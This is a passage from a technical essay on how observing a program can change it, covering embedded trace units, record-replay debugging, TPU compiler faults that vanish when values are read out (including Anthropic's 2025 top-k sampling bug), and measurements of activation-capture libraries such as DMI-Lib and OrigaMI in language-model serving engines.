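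IAR Systems, which sells debug probes of this kind, says in *Non-intrusive debugging with ETM trace* that the method traces every instruction without affecting the system. In its example, a light that should blink goes out after about 30 seconds, though the main program looks correct. The engineer steps backwards through the trace and finds that a timer interrupt has been writing to the memory address that holds the light's state. The engineer didn't need to add any code or suspect the interrupt beforehand.

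Trace needs the right hardware. The trace unit is optional on some chips, including the Cortex-M3, and the board has to connect the trace pins to a socket, which even some evaluation boards don't do. Arm also doesn't allow a separate stream of data values on its application processors, the kind used in phones, so an engineer tracing one can see which instructions ran but not every value they handled.

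The "non-intrusive" label is not always accurate either. Arm's specification (2020) sets no limit on how much tracing may slow the processor, and it permits designs in which tracing always has some impact. A processor can produce trace data faster than the pins can carry it. Arm's *Embedded Trace Macrocell* (2006), part of the Cortex-M3 manual, describes a buffer of only 16 bytes. When the buffer fills, the trace unit must either lose data or make the processor wait.

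The Cortex-M3 has no built-in way to stall the processor, so it normally loses some trace data. Arm considered stalling unlikely to be acceptable in a typical application, but suggested that an engineer could use external circuitry to stall the processor, get a complete trace, and compare it with the partial trace from a normal run.

Later trace units can include a register that controls this trade-off. In its documentation for one chip, Nordic Semiconductor labels the lowest setting "zero invasion", which has a greater risk of overflow, and the highest "maximum invasion", which has less. Arm (2026) instead calls the lowest setting "minimal", because some chips may slow down even then.

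The losses can be large. In a mailing-list exchange with Mathieu (2019), Google engineer Yabin Cui reported about 21,000 buffer overflows while collecting 5.3 megabytes of trace on what appeared to be a Qualcomm phone chip, or roughly one every 250 bytes. Mathieu replied that Linux gave users no access to the stall level because nobody had needed it. The trace unit does mark each overflow with a packet, so engineers know that data is missing and don't mistake the gap for code that never ran.

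### Recording a run and replaying it

Another approach is to record just enough of a run to repeat it exactly, then debug the repeat. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey built such a system, Instant Replay, for a parallel computer with 128 processors. A single process normally does the same thing every time if it receives the same inputs in the same order, so the system only needs to save the order in which processes access the data they exchange, not the data itself.

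Each shared object has a version number, which goes up by one whenever a process changes the object. During the original run, each process keeps a list of the versions it used. During the replay, each process waits to use an object until the object reaches the version on that process's list. The programmer can then add print statements or halt a process at a breakpoint without changing the order in which processes use the objects, because the other processes wait for the versions they need.

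LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey measured the overhead of recording on a program that solves linear equations by Gaussian elimination. The first version of their system slowed the program severely on more than 8 processors. Much of the slowdown came from recording every time a process checked for a message, even when there wasn't one. After they recorded only successful checks, the overhead fell below 1% for up to 64 processors. For a larger problem on 64 processors, the record took up 400 kilobytes, whereas saving every message would have taken over 150 megabytes.

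Gaussian elimination suited this measurement because it takes the same amount of work whatever order the processes run in. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey also tried a program that searches for a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square once. Three successive runs took 18, 38 and 52 seconds and found three different solutions. With so much variation between runs, they could not tell how much the recording had slowed the program.

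Song's later recording tool increased the running time of 11 desktop programs by a geometric mean of 1.46%. The slowdown depended heavily on how often the threads interacted. One program, which produced over two million events per second, ran 76% slower. Although the thesis is about embedded software, Song ran these tests on a desktop Intel processor.

Replay has other limits. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey thought real-time programs might be poor candidates for it, because the replay has to deliver each interrupt at the same point in the program as before, and recording those points could slow the program badly. This would rule out many systems like the motor controller. Song's tool does not record ordinary memory accesses, so a data race can send the replay down a different path, as happened with one of the 11 programs. The tool detected an unexpected event and stopped, and Song had to fix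 the race before the replay would work.

A replay also reproduces any change that recording made to the original run. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey intended the overhead of recording to be low enough to leave it on during every run. If the program always runs with recording on, any fault that appears in use is already recorded, and there are no unrecorded runs in which the program might behave differently.

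Song wanted to know what the program would have done without the recording. Measuring this directly is difficult because any further measurement adds its own delay, so Song recorded how long the added code took, subtracted that time, and simulated the order in which the events would then have occurred. If the simulated order differs from the recorded one, the recording has changed the program's behaviour. The method assumes that the program has no data races and that the operating system always runs the highest-priority thread.

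## Compiler faults on AI chips that vanish when values are read out

Debuggers for embedded processors mostly disturb a program that has already been compiled. But on the chips that run large language models, asking to see a value can change what the compiler produces, so the engineer inspects a different program. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and Google have each described faults that changed or disappeared under debugging.

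Both cases involve Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Programmers often write for them in JAX, a Python library, and the XLA compiler turns the program into machine instructions. XLA relies heavily on kernel fusion. In *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme compiled a small calculation of the kind transformers use, and XLA merged about 25 operations into 6.

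### The missing top token

Claude's software picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. It selects these candidates by taking tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires finding the largest numbers in a long list, a task called top-k selection, where k is how many numbers to find.

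Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how this step went wrong. In December 2024, the company's engineers discovered that the software on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting that should always choose that token (greedy decoding). They added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 23 in the ordinary 32-bit format. *Control MXU Floating Point Precision* (Ho, 2025) gives the example of 1.00390625, which becomes exactly 1 in bfloat16. But the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so XLA can save time by running some of the operations in 32 bits. The compiler setting xla_allow_excess_precision permits this by default.

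Extra precision can cause errors if only some of the steps have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. Near 0.4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits, it gets 0.4010. If the next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010, it discards both.

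In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced the December problem to this mismatch. They rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). It exposed a deeper fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which the workaround had been hiding.

### What approximate top-k is supposed to lose

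Finding the largest numbers in a list exactly can be slow on a TPU, because more than 95% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is in units that only multiply matrices. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) measured this on one layer of an open language model. Selecting the top 2% of activations took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced them, and an approximate method available in JAX took 9 times as long as the multiplication.

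The approximate method first distributes the numbers among buckets, one bucket at a time in rotation, and keeps only the largest number in each. It then sorts the numbers it kept and returns the top k. If two of the true top k land in the same bucket, the method discards the smaller one.

The number ranked j-th therefore survives only if none of the j − 1 larger numbers shares its bucket. With B buckets and random placement, the chance of this is about

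$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{j-1}$$

If the number ranked k-th is to survive with probability r, the method needs

$$B \ge \frac{1}{1 - r^{1/(k-1)}}$$

This matches the rule that Samaga and colleagues quote from the method's original design. At JAX's default target of 95%, the rule gives about 960 buckets for the top 50 tokens. The 50th token goes missing about 5% of the time and the second about 0.1% of the time. The most probable token never goes missing, because no other token in its bucket can rank higher.

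The fault in Claude's software was therefore not an ordinary approximation error. Anthropic reports that the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, including dropping the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Google's AI agents found a compiler fault in another top-k routine, described in *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026). In this example, XLA spreads a list of 1,024 rows across the chip's 128 parallel lanes, with 8 rows in each. The item at position m in lane l comes from row 128m + l, but the compiled code calculated m + 8l. For position 3 in lane 5, it would report row 43 instead of row 389. If the rows were tokens, the sampler would receive a high probability attached to the wrong token. This may not be the fault that affected Claude, but it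 shows how a compiler error in one index calculation can make a correct search return the wrong results.

### "Whether debugging tools were enabled"

According to Anthropic, the fault in Claude's software changed with factors that should have been irrelevant, such as the neighbouring operations "and whether debugging tools were enabled". The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, perhaps because the batch size had changed.

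The postmortem does not name the debugging tools or state whether they made the fault appear or disappear, but JAX's documentation suggests how they could have. According to *Compiled prints and breakpoints*, adding a print statement changes the computation that XLA compiles. XLA may then fuse operations differently, which can change the numerical results and "affect the behavior you're trying to investigate".

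In the documentation's example, a program multiplies a matrix by a vector, adds a constant and sets any negative results to zero. XLA might fuse these steps and store only the final result. Printing the intermediate values forces the program to store them and copy them to the main processor.

A JAX breakpoint disturbs the program even more, because it forces the program to store every value in the current chain of function calls. It also doesn't let the user step through the code. It is more like a logging call than a hardware breakpoint on a microcontroller, which leaves the program unchanged.

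Anthropic confirmed that the top-k fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so Anthropic rolled back the change there on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change as a precaution. That was sensible, because a fault that depends on batch size and debugging tools may affect users even when engineers cannot reproduce it.

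Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Two unrelated faults were also degrading responses at the time, which made users' reports harder to interpret. Roune, a former software lead for Google's third-generation TPU, calls intermittent correctness bugs the worst kind because they can pass testing and cause serious problems for a long time before anyone notices.

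Anthropic worked with Google's compiler team on a compiler fix but didn't wait for it. Its engineers switched to exact top-k, which they found was no longer prohibitively slow, and standardised some other operations on 32-bit precision. These changes removed the faulty operation from Claude's sampling code but did not provide a way to observe such a fault without changing it. Google's engineers worked on that problem for their own TPU programs.

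### Why a barrier can make a fault disappear

A TPU has a large main memory outside the processor chip and a smaller, faster memory on the chip. Its arithmetic units work directly on vector registers, which each hold an 8-by-128 block of numbers. The compiler plans every movement of data between these three levels. A fused kernel typically cuts its inputs into tiles, brings each tile onto the chip in turn, performs all its operations there, and writes only the final results back to main memory.

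Engineers who suspect an operation in the middle of such a kernel have no stored value to inspect. Google sampled about 200,000 programs from its own data centres and found fused kernels with as many as 5,900 operations. The obvious way to read an intermediate value is to insert a barrier, which stops the compiler from merging the operations on either side of it. This splits the kernel in two, and the first half must write its result to main memory, where the engineer can read it.

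Cano and colleagues call this "a classic pitfall", because splitting the kernel changes three other things and frequently makes the fault vanish:

- **Tiling.** Each of the two new kernels has its own loops and its own way of cutting up the data. In one fault, XLA had fused a convolution (a sliding weighted sum) with a step that adds up the results. The kernel visited the same output tile twice and should have added the second partial sum to the first, but it overwrote the first instead. The compiler had left out the record of visited tiles to save a few bytes. A customer's evaluation metrics dropped by a factor of 100. A barrier between the convolution and the addition would have removed the combined loop, and probably the fault as well.
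- **Data movement.** A kernel usually fetches the next tile while it works on the current one. If it lacks the right synchronisation, it may read a tile before the data has arrived. This is a race condition, and a barrier can hide it by changing when the transfers happen, just as a logging call can hide a race between two threads.
- **Register allocation.** The compiler chooses which register holds each value. A faulty choice may let one instruction overwrite a value that another still needs. After a split, the compiler chooses again, and the two values may no longer collide.

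In the previous section's motor controller and two-thread counter, the extra code changed the result by taking time. A barrier can change the result even if it takes no time, because adding it changes how the compiler translates code that the engineer didn't touch. Activation hooks can similarly disrupt fusion on GPUs.

The paper doesn't report how many faults disappeared when engineers inserted barriers. Google's wider testing programme had led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, with another 103 under review, but most of the evidence about vanishing faults comes from one worked example.

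### When x minus rounded x is zero

Some programs deliberately calculate how much a number loses in rounding. They convert a 32-bit number x to a narrower format, convert it back and subtract the result from x:

$$r = x - \text{widen}(\text{round}_{16}(x))$$

One use is to get accurate products from hardware that multiplies only low-precision numbers. Ho gives a decimal example in which the hardware accepts only two digits and the program must compute 9.111 × 9.222, which is about 84.02. Rounding the inputs gives 9.1 × 9.2 = 83.72. The program can instead split the numbers into 9.1 + 0.011 and 9.2 + 0.022, multiply the parts separately and add the products. Without the tiny product of the two small parts, the sum is 84.0214. The small parts are the rounding residuals, so if they came out as zero, the result would be 83.72 again.

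Cano and colleagues found this in a fused TPU kernel. The source code contained the conversions to 16 bits and back, and both remained after XLA's high-level optimisation, so an engineer reading the optimised program would have seen nothing wrong.

The fault appeared when XLA translated the fused kernel into low-level instructions. By default, XLA keeps intermediate values in 32-bit registers, so it skipped both conversions. The "rounded" value was therefore a copy of x, and the subtraction gave x − x = 0. All 131,072 results were exactly zero, whereas at least 93.7% were nonzero on the reference platform.

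If an engineer splits the kernel to look at the rounded value, the first half has to store that value in main memory. The program declares it as a 16-bit number, so storing it rounds it. The second half reads back the rounded value, and the subtraction gives the right answer. The comparison below uses Ho's number from earlier and bfloat16. Google's example uses another 16-bit format, but the fault is the same.

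| | Value subtracted from 1.00390625 | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 1 | 0.00390625 |
| Intact fused kernel | 1.00390625 | 0 |
| Kernel split to read the value | 1 | 0.00390625 |

The split kernel's output matched the reference bit for bit. An engineer who tested only the split kernel would have concluded that the calculation was correct, even though the version in use still returned zeros.

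Both this fault and Claude's dropped token in December 2024 arose because XLA kept more precision than the program specified. Anthropic described the compiler's behaviour in the December case as expected under the default setting, and one can make the same defence here. For most calculations, skipping a conversion to 16 bits and back saves time and makes the result more accurate. But this program depended on the rounding error, which the extra precision removed.

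### Halting the chip and reading its registers

Google's remedy starts by finding the faulty kernel. More than 40% of the programs in the sample had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused kernel counted as one, which is too many to inspect by hand. A tool cuts the program into pieces, runs each fused kernel on a TPU, and compares the output with that of an unfused version. If the two disagree, it compares the kernel's output with that of a slower software model of the calculation. OpenXLA's *HLO Isolation User Guide* documents a public version of this tool, which by default allows a relative error of 0.1.

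This step uses the disturbance as a test. Splitting a kernel should change its output only by small rounding differences, so a large change indicates a fault. In the rounding example, the relative error was 100%, so the kernel ranked first among the suspects.

The test can miss faults, though. A kernel passes if it agrees with either reference, so an error that also occurs in the unfused version goes undetected. To run a kernel on its own, the tool also has to place the kernel's inputs and outputs in main memory instead of on the chip. A fault that depends on the neighbouring operations, as the one in Claude's software did, might not appear when the kernel runs this way.

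Once the tool has identified a kernel, the engineers need to find the operation inside it that goes wrong. Cano and colleagues describe a procedure that leaves the compiled code unchanged:

1. The software model runs the calculation and saves the expected result of every operation.
2. The debugger halts the TensorCore, the part of the TPU that does the arithmetic, at the start of the intact kernel.
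3. It steps through the kernel and reads the vector registers after each operation.
4. It assembles the blocks from the registers into a complete array, compares the array with the expected one and deletes it to free memory.
5. If the two differ, it produces a report that shows which operation diverged and where in the array the largest error is.

In the rounding example, the registers still held the unrounded x after both conversions. The engineers then forced 16-bit rounding in that kernel, which restored every residual exactly without changing the 32-bit arithmetic in the rest of the model.

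This is much like debugging a microcontroller over JTAG. In both cases, the engineer halts the production chip, steps through the code that will ship and reads the registers. The main addition is automatic comparison with expected values, which a TPU needs because a single operation can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers. An embedded engineer can often spot a wrong variable by eye.

Stepping has the same weakness on both kinds of chip, because it preserves the code but not the timing. On the AVR microcontrollers described earlier, a serial circuit could finish sending a byte while the program was halted, which hid faults in code that waited for it. Similarly, if a TPU kernel reads a tile too early at full speed, stepping may give the transfer time to finish, so the registers would hold the right data. The rounding fault doesn't depend on timing, so it still appears during stepping.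 Google's engineers concentrated on faults that repeat exactly and report that their methods only occasionally reveal race conditions.

The paper gives no figure for how much stepping slows a kernel, but it discusses the overhead of moving the data. An array of 131,072 32-bit numbers takes up 524,288 bytes, so saving 10,000 such arrays would require over 5 gigabytes. Google therefore computes a 16-byte summary of each array on the chip (its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation) and saves full arrays only around the point where the results first diverge. The summaries would easily reveal an array of zeros but not numbers in the wrong order, because reordering an array changes none of the four statistics.

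Building a reliable reference also took considerable work. The software model has to imitate the TPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials, or it will report faults that aren't there. Random test inputs also caused false alarms, such as when a kernel took the square root of a negative number. Google found that compiler engineers stopped trusting the alerts if even 5% of them were false.

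Engineers can measure a TPU with less overhead if they only need to know how it spends its time. OpenXLA's *XProf*, a profiler that uses hardware events and counters, typically adds less than 1%, but it doesn't show the values inside a fused kernel. To see those without recompiling the kernel, engineers have to halt the chip. They can't do that on a TPU that is serving users, so they have to reproduce the fault on another one first.

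## Copying activations out of a serving engine: the DMI-Lib measurements

Engineers can't halt a chip that is answering users' requests, so they have to copy a language model's activations while it runs. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues described DMI-Lib, a library they built to do this on GPUs. They tested whether a model's output was bit-for-bit identical with and without the copying, and measured how much DMI-Lib and several other tools slowed the engine. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether passive reading changes what a language model computes.

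### How an ordinary hook holds up the GPU

The Python program that runs a model doesn't wait for each kernel to finish. It places kernels in a queue and runs ahead of the GPU, so the GPU always has work waiting. A simple hook that saves a layer's output breaks this arrangement:

```python
def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.cpu())

layer.register_forward_hook(save)
```

The call to `.cpu()` copies the output to the main processor's memory:

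1. Python reaches the hook before the GPU has computed the output, so it stops and waits for the GPU to catch up.
2. The output travels over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the main processor.
3. Python continues and queues the next layer's kernels. Until then, the GPU has nothing further to compute.

A 36-layer model with one hook per layer stops 36 times in every step. The hooks also prevent the use of CUDA graphs, so Python has to launch every kernel separately.

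An engine first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces one token per step (decoding). Yu and colleagues timed both stages in Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for open models. They used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. The table shows how much longer a step took with copying than without.

| Method | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.36% | 5.05% |
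| DMI-Lib with Python hooks in place of its GPU buffer | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option to return activations | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

The built-in option barely disturbs the model's computation but makes it wait for the copies. It was much slower in prefill because it had to move activations for 8,192 tokens, compared with 64 in a decoding step.

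When DMI-Lib ran without its GPU buffer, by contrast, almost all of its overhead came from slower computation, because the Python hooks disrupted the compiled code and prevented CUDA graph replay. The slowdown was greater in decoding than in prefill, probably because each kernel does little work during decoding, so the time to launch it matters more. PyTorch hooks were slow in both stages because they disrupt the computation and also wait for the copies to finish.

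### Copying within the GPU first

DMI-Lib avoids both problems by copying each activation to another part of the GPU's own memory and moving it to the main processor later. Its hook is a PyTorch operator that becomes part of the model's compiled code, so a CUDA graph can include it. The copying works as follows:

1. When the GPU reaches the hook, a kernel copies the activation into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses.
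2. After the copy finishes, the kernel writes a 64-byte record with the activation's location and length to a second ring buffer, which the main processor can check cheaply.
3. A separate thread on the main processor looks for new records. Once enough have accumulated, it copies the data over PCIe while the GPU continues to run the model.
4. The software matches each activation with a list of the requests and tokens in that step, cuts it into one piece per request and sends the pieces to a database.

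The list in the last step is ready before the model runs, because the engine knows which requests are in the batch and which hooks will run. So the GPU doesn't have to stop for the main processor to label the data.

DMI-Lib resembles the trace unit on an embedded processor, which also puts its record in a buffer for other equipment to collect. But a trace unit is a separate circuit, whereas DMI-Lib's copying kernels run on the same GPU as the model and use some of the GPU's time. They also add operations to the compiled model, which might change the results as well as the speed.

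### Which hooks changed the output

Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, in vLLM with hooks at different positions. They compared its output with the same model's output without hooks, first in bfloat16, the format models like this one normally run in, and then in 32-bit precision.

Several of the positions are inside the attention part of a layer. For each token, attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each of them, then adds up their values using those weights. The full set of weights is called the attention pattern.

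| Hook position | Output in bfloat16 | Output in 32-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Bitwise identical | Bitwise identical |
| Attention queries and keys | Different | Bitwise identical |
| Attention values and outputs | Bitwise identical | Bitwise identical |
| Attention scores and patterns | Not readable | Not readable |
| MLP inputs, intermediate values and outputs | Bitwise identical | Bitwise identical |
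| Final normalisation and final token scores | Bitwise identical | Bitwise identical |

In 32-bit precision, hooks on the residual stream and on the normalisation steps within each layer also left the output bitwise identical. Yu and colleagues conclude that most hook positions have no effect on the output.

A GPU can copy thousands of numbers out of a running model and still produce exactly the same output, so not every instrument disturbs what it measures. But passive reading is not always harmless, since hooks on the queries and keys changed the result even though they wrote nothing back.

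### How a copied value gets rounded

Yu and colleagues attribute the change to disrupted kernel fusion, which can force the GPU to round a value that a fused kernel would have kept in 32 bits.

Queries and keys are vulnerable because Qwen3 processes them further before using them. It normalises each vector, then rotates pairs of numbers in it by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one normalised pair is 1.301 and 0.44, and that the cosine and sine of the angle are 0.8 and 0.6. A fused kernel computes the first number of the rotated pair as

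$$0.8 \times 1.301 - 0.6 \times 0.44 = 0.7768$$

and stores it as 0.77734, the nearest bfloat16 number. With a hook between the two operations, the GPU first has to store the pair, which rounds it to 1.3046875 and 0.439453125. The calculation becomes

$$0.8 \times 1.3046875 - 0.6 \times 0.439453125 = 0.7801$$

and the nearest bfloat16 number is now 0.78125. The two results are neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, about half a percent apart. Later layers then compute with the changed number.

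In 32-bit precision, the hook copies the same value from the same place, but storing the value no longer rounds it. The output was then bitwise identical, which supports the explanation. The same explanation would also account for why hooks on the attention values had no effect. The model uses these values without normalising or rotating them, so there is probably no fusion for the hook to break.

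In the example, the hook records 1.3046875, which is exactly the number the model used while the hook was attached. Without the hook, the model used 1.301, so the recorded number is slightly wrong as a measurement of the undisturbed model. A similar thing happened in the TPU kernel that produced rounding residuals of zero until engineers split it.

vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists a fusion of exactly these two operations, the normalisation and the rotation. It is off by default, so the hook in the test more likely broke a fusion that PyTorch's compiler had made on its own. Which operations the compiler fuses can vary with the model, the GPU and the software version, so the list of harmless positions may vary too.

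The residual stream needs particular care because many activation probes read it. When vLLM splits a model across several recent NVIDIA GPUs, by default it fuses the step that combines their partial results with the normalisation that follows. The fused step can also include the addition to the residual stream. The vLLM project estimates the gain from this fusion at 5–20%. Qwen3-0.6B easily fits on one GPU, where there are no partial results to combine. An operator who reads the residual stream of a larger model in bfloat16 should therefore repeat the bitwise comparison on the actual deployment.

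Tests by Fireworks AI, which runs models for customers, give some idea of how much a single fusion can affect token probabilities. With all fusions off, the average divergence between two sets of probabilities was 0.000070. Turning on one fusion in the MLP raised it to 0.000193, still well below the company's limit of 0.001. Fireworks AI was testing a different model and changing the fusion deliberately, so a hook's effect could be larger or smaller.

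Yu and colleagues' table records whether the output changed but not by how much, and they did not test whether the changed bits altered any of the model's answers.

### Attention patterns

An engine that uses ordinary fused attention never stores the attention pattern, so there is no pattern to copy. A pattern has one weight for every pair of tokens, so a text of 16,000 tokens needs 256 million weights, or 512 megabytes in a 16-bit format, for each of the many attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation) in a layer.

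FlashAttention, the usual fused kernel, avoids this cost by working through the keys in blocks. If s<sub>c</sub> is the score for key c, its weight is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The sum covers all the keys, so the kernel can't compute any final weight until it has processed the last block. It keeps a running sum and a running total of the weighted values, and discards the scores as it goes. At the end, it divides the total by the sum, which gives the correct output without storing the attention pattern.

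A researcher can switch to an older attention kernel that does store the pattern. Yu and colleagues did this to show two kinds of attention head in Qwen3-0.6B, one of which links a repeated name to its first appearance. But the researcher is then studying the model with a kernel that may round differently from the one that normally serves users.

Another way is to save the queries and keys and recompute the attention weights from them. The IBM plug-in described in *vLLM Hook v1* does this to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. DMI-Lib's hooks changed the output when they were placed on queries and keys. The plug-in may avoid the extra rounding because it copies them from the inputs to the attention component, which the attention kernel needs in memory anyway. *vLLM Hook v1* states that capturing values leaves the model's generation intact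 but reports no bitwise test.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a system for running interpretability tools inside vLLM, changes the fused attention kernel itself. Its kernel, FlashInspect, saves only the attention weights that are at least a threshold τ. After each block, it computes every new key's share of the running sum and keeps the key if that share is at least τ. The sum can only grow, so a key's share can only fall, and the kernel can safely discard any key that starts below τ. A second kernel computes the final weights and removes any that have fallen below τ.

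The weights for each query add up to 1, so at most 1/τ weights can reach the threshold τ. With τ at 0.01, FlashInspect returns at most 100 weights per query, however long the text is. If the temporary buffer fills up, the kernel marks the result as incomplete, just as a trace unit marks an overflow. Blum and colleagues never saw the buffer fill up in their experiments.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the attention weights. It doesn't provide the whole attention pattern, but many tools that use attention weights need only the large ones.

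### How much the tools slowed a model down

Yu and colleagues ran their main speed tests on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with three open models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first ran 500 requests offline in Hugging Face Transformers, using prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. The table gives the range of overheads across models and batch sizes, with the average in brackets. NNsight is a Python library that lets researchers read and change a model's activations.

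| Tool | One hook per layer | Seven hooks per layer |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% (1.9%) | 0.4–6.8% (3.6%) |
| Hugging Face's own outputs, saved at every step | 20.0–42.5% (29.1%) | Not available |
| PyTorch hooks | – | 34.0–59.8% (46.9%) |
| NNsight | 21.4–57.2% (39.1%) | 54.1–71.2% (62.3%) |

The setting with one hook per layer also included two hooks at the end of the model, or equivalent outputs. NNsight ran out of memory on the largest model with seven hooks per layer and a batch size of 64.

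Blum and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown for NNsight. Using it to change the activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the time between tokens by 154%. The same change raised it by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library, and by 1.2% with OrigaMI. The researchers compared each tool with vLLM running at full speed with CUDA graphs, which NNsight and TransformerLens don't use. A tool's overhead thus depends partly on how fast the engine runs without the tool.

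Yu and colleagues also tested tools in live serving, with requests arriving at random times. Each tool had to copy every layer's activations to CPU memory. At one request per second, users of an unmonitored vLLM waited 12 to 34 milliseconds for the first token, depending on the model. With vLLM-Hook, IBM's plug-in, they waited 152 to 252 milliseconds, and each later token took 5 to 8 times as long as normal.

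TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, has a debugging interface that can return activations. With this interface on, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per token, compared with 4.5 on vLLM without monitoring. Part of the difference could come from differences between the two engines rather than from the interface.

DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

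The results for vLLM-Hook are out of date because Yu and colleagues tested version 0, which waited for each copy and prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1, released in November 2026, keeps the graphs by default. *vLLM Hook v1* describes the remaining decoding overhead as small but gives no figure.

vLLM has since added its own way to save activations. vLLM reused existing features to limit the effect on normal serving, and the new tool borrows a mechanism designed for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check. According to IBM's *vLLM Hook*, this requires loading a draft model, which takes up memory that could otherwise hold requests. IBM also reports that its plug-in and vLLM's tool capture numerically equivalent values. Such agreement is a useful check against misreading, but two instruments could agree with each other while both disturb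 the model.

*Beyond Hidden States*, a ProjectDMX blog post from DMI-Lib's developers, compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's tool on Qwen3-4B. vLLM's tool saves 37 sets of activations, only for prompt tokens. DMI-Lib's fullest setting runs about 438 hooks and also works during decoding. That setting includes the queries and keys, so it would probably change the output in bfloat16.

In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, the developers report how much each tool reduced the speed of prefill on an NVIDIA A100 GPU:

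| Batch size | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 14.0% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| vLLM's own tool | 20.4% | 34.9% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

All the measurements of DMI-Lib come from the team that developed it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Deep Model Inspection*, an earlier poster by Yu, Xiong and colleagues, reports similar overheads of 3.9–6.4% on a consumer GPU with CUDA graphs. The largest model in these tests has 14 billion parameters. The software's public repository, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, lists support for only a few families of open models and two engines.

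Blum and colleagues' results suggest that low overhead is possible for larger models too. They tested OrigaMI on models of up to 123 billion parameters, and nine interpretability tools reduced speed by an average of 1.84%. Most of these tools do only a small amount of computation, at a few places in the model. A sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much longer list of features, increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1% when applied to one layer and by 13.5–42.8% when applied to five.

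### When the hooks produce too much data

Copying activations in the background works only if PCIe can carry them away as fast as the model produces them. If the hooks fill a buffer of size S at rate g and the link empties it at a lower rate e, the buffer is full after

$$t = \frac{S}{g - e}$$

If the hooks produce 45 gigabytes per second and the link carries 25, a 2-gigabyte buffer fills in a tenth of a second. Doubling the buffer would only double that time.

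Yu and colleagues caused such an overload by turning on 325 hooks during prefill, including attention patterns from an older attention kernel. With a small set of hooks, DMI-Lib had increased the running time by 12.9–31.6%. With all 325, the increase was 574.9–725.9%, depending on buffer size, so the model took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. DMI-Lib lost almost all its advantage over PyTorch hooks, which increased the running time by 807.0%, because it too had to wait for the link.

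The small overhead that ProjectDMX reports at a batch size of 32 is hard to explain. vLLM's tool saves 37 vectors per token, each containing 2,560 two-byte numbers, and DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data. At the model's speed of 23,995 tokens per second, DMI-Lib would have produced about 59 gigabytes per second, nearly twice the roughly 32 that an A100's PCIe link can carry in one direction. Either the run was short enough for the buffers to absorb the excess, or DMI-Lib did not export everything during the measurement.

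An operator can choose what DMI-Lib does when the buffer fills. By default, it keeps all the data and makes the model wait. It can instead stop recording some requests, starting with the most recent ones or with those that don't match a pattern the operator has set. In one test, recording fewer requests reduced the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%. Arm's trace units involve the same choice between stalling the processor and losing part of the record.

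An overloaded engine may be a problem even for a researcher who cares only about the output. Waiting for the link does not itself round any numbers, but a slower engine will have more requests waiting when it chooses the next batch, and the size of the batch can affect rounding.

The memory DMI-Lib uses can also reduce the batch size. When Yu and colleagues turned DMI-Lib on, the largest Qwen3-14B batch that fitted on an 80-gigabyte H100 fell from 124 requests to 116. Batch size can affect rounding, so copying activations may change a model's output even when every hook is at a position that passed the bitwise test.

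### Comparing runs with and without the hooks

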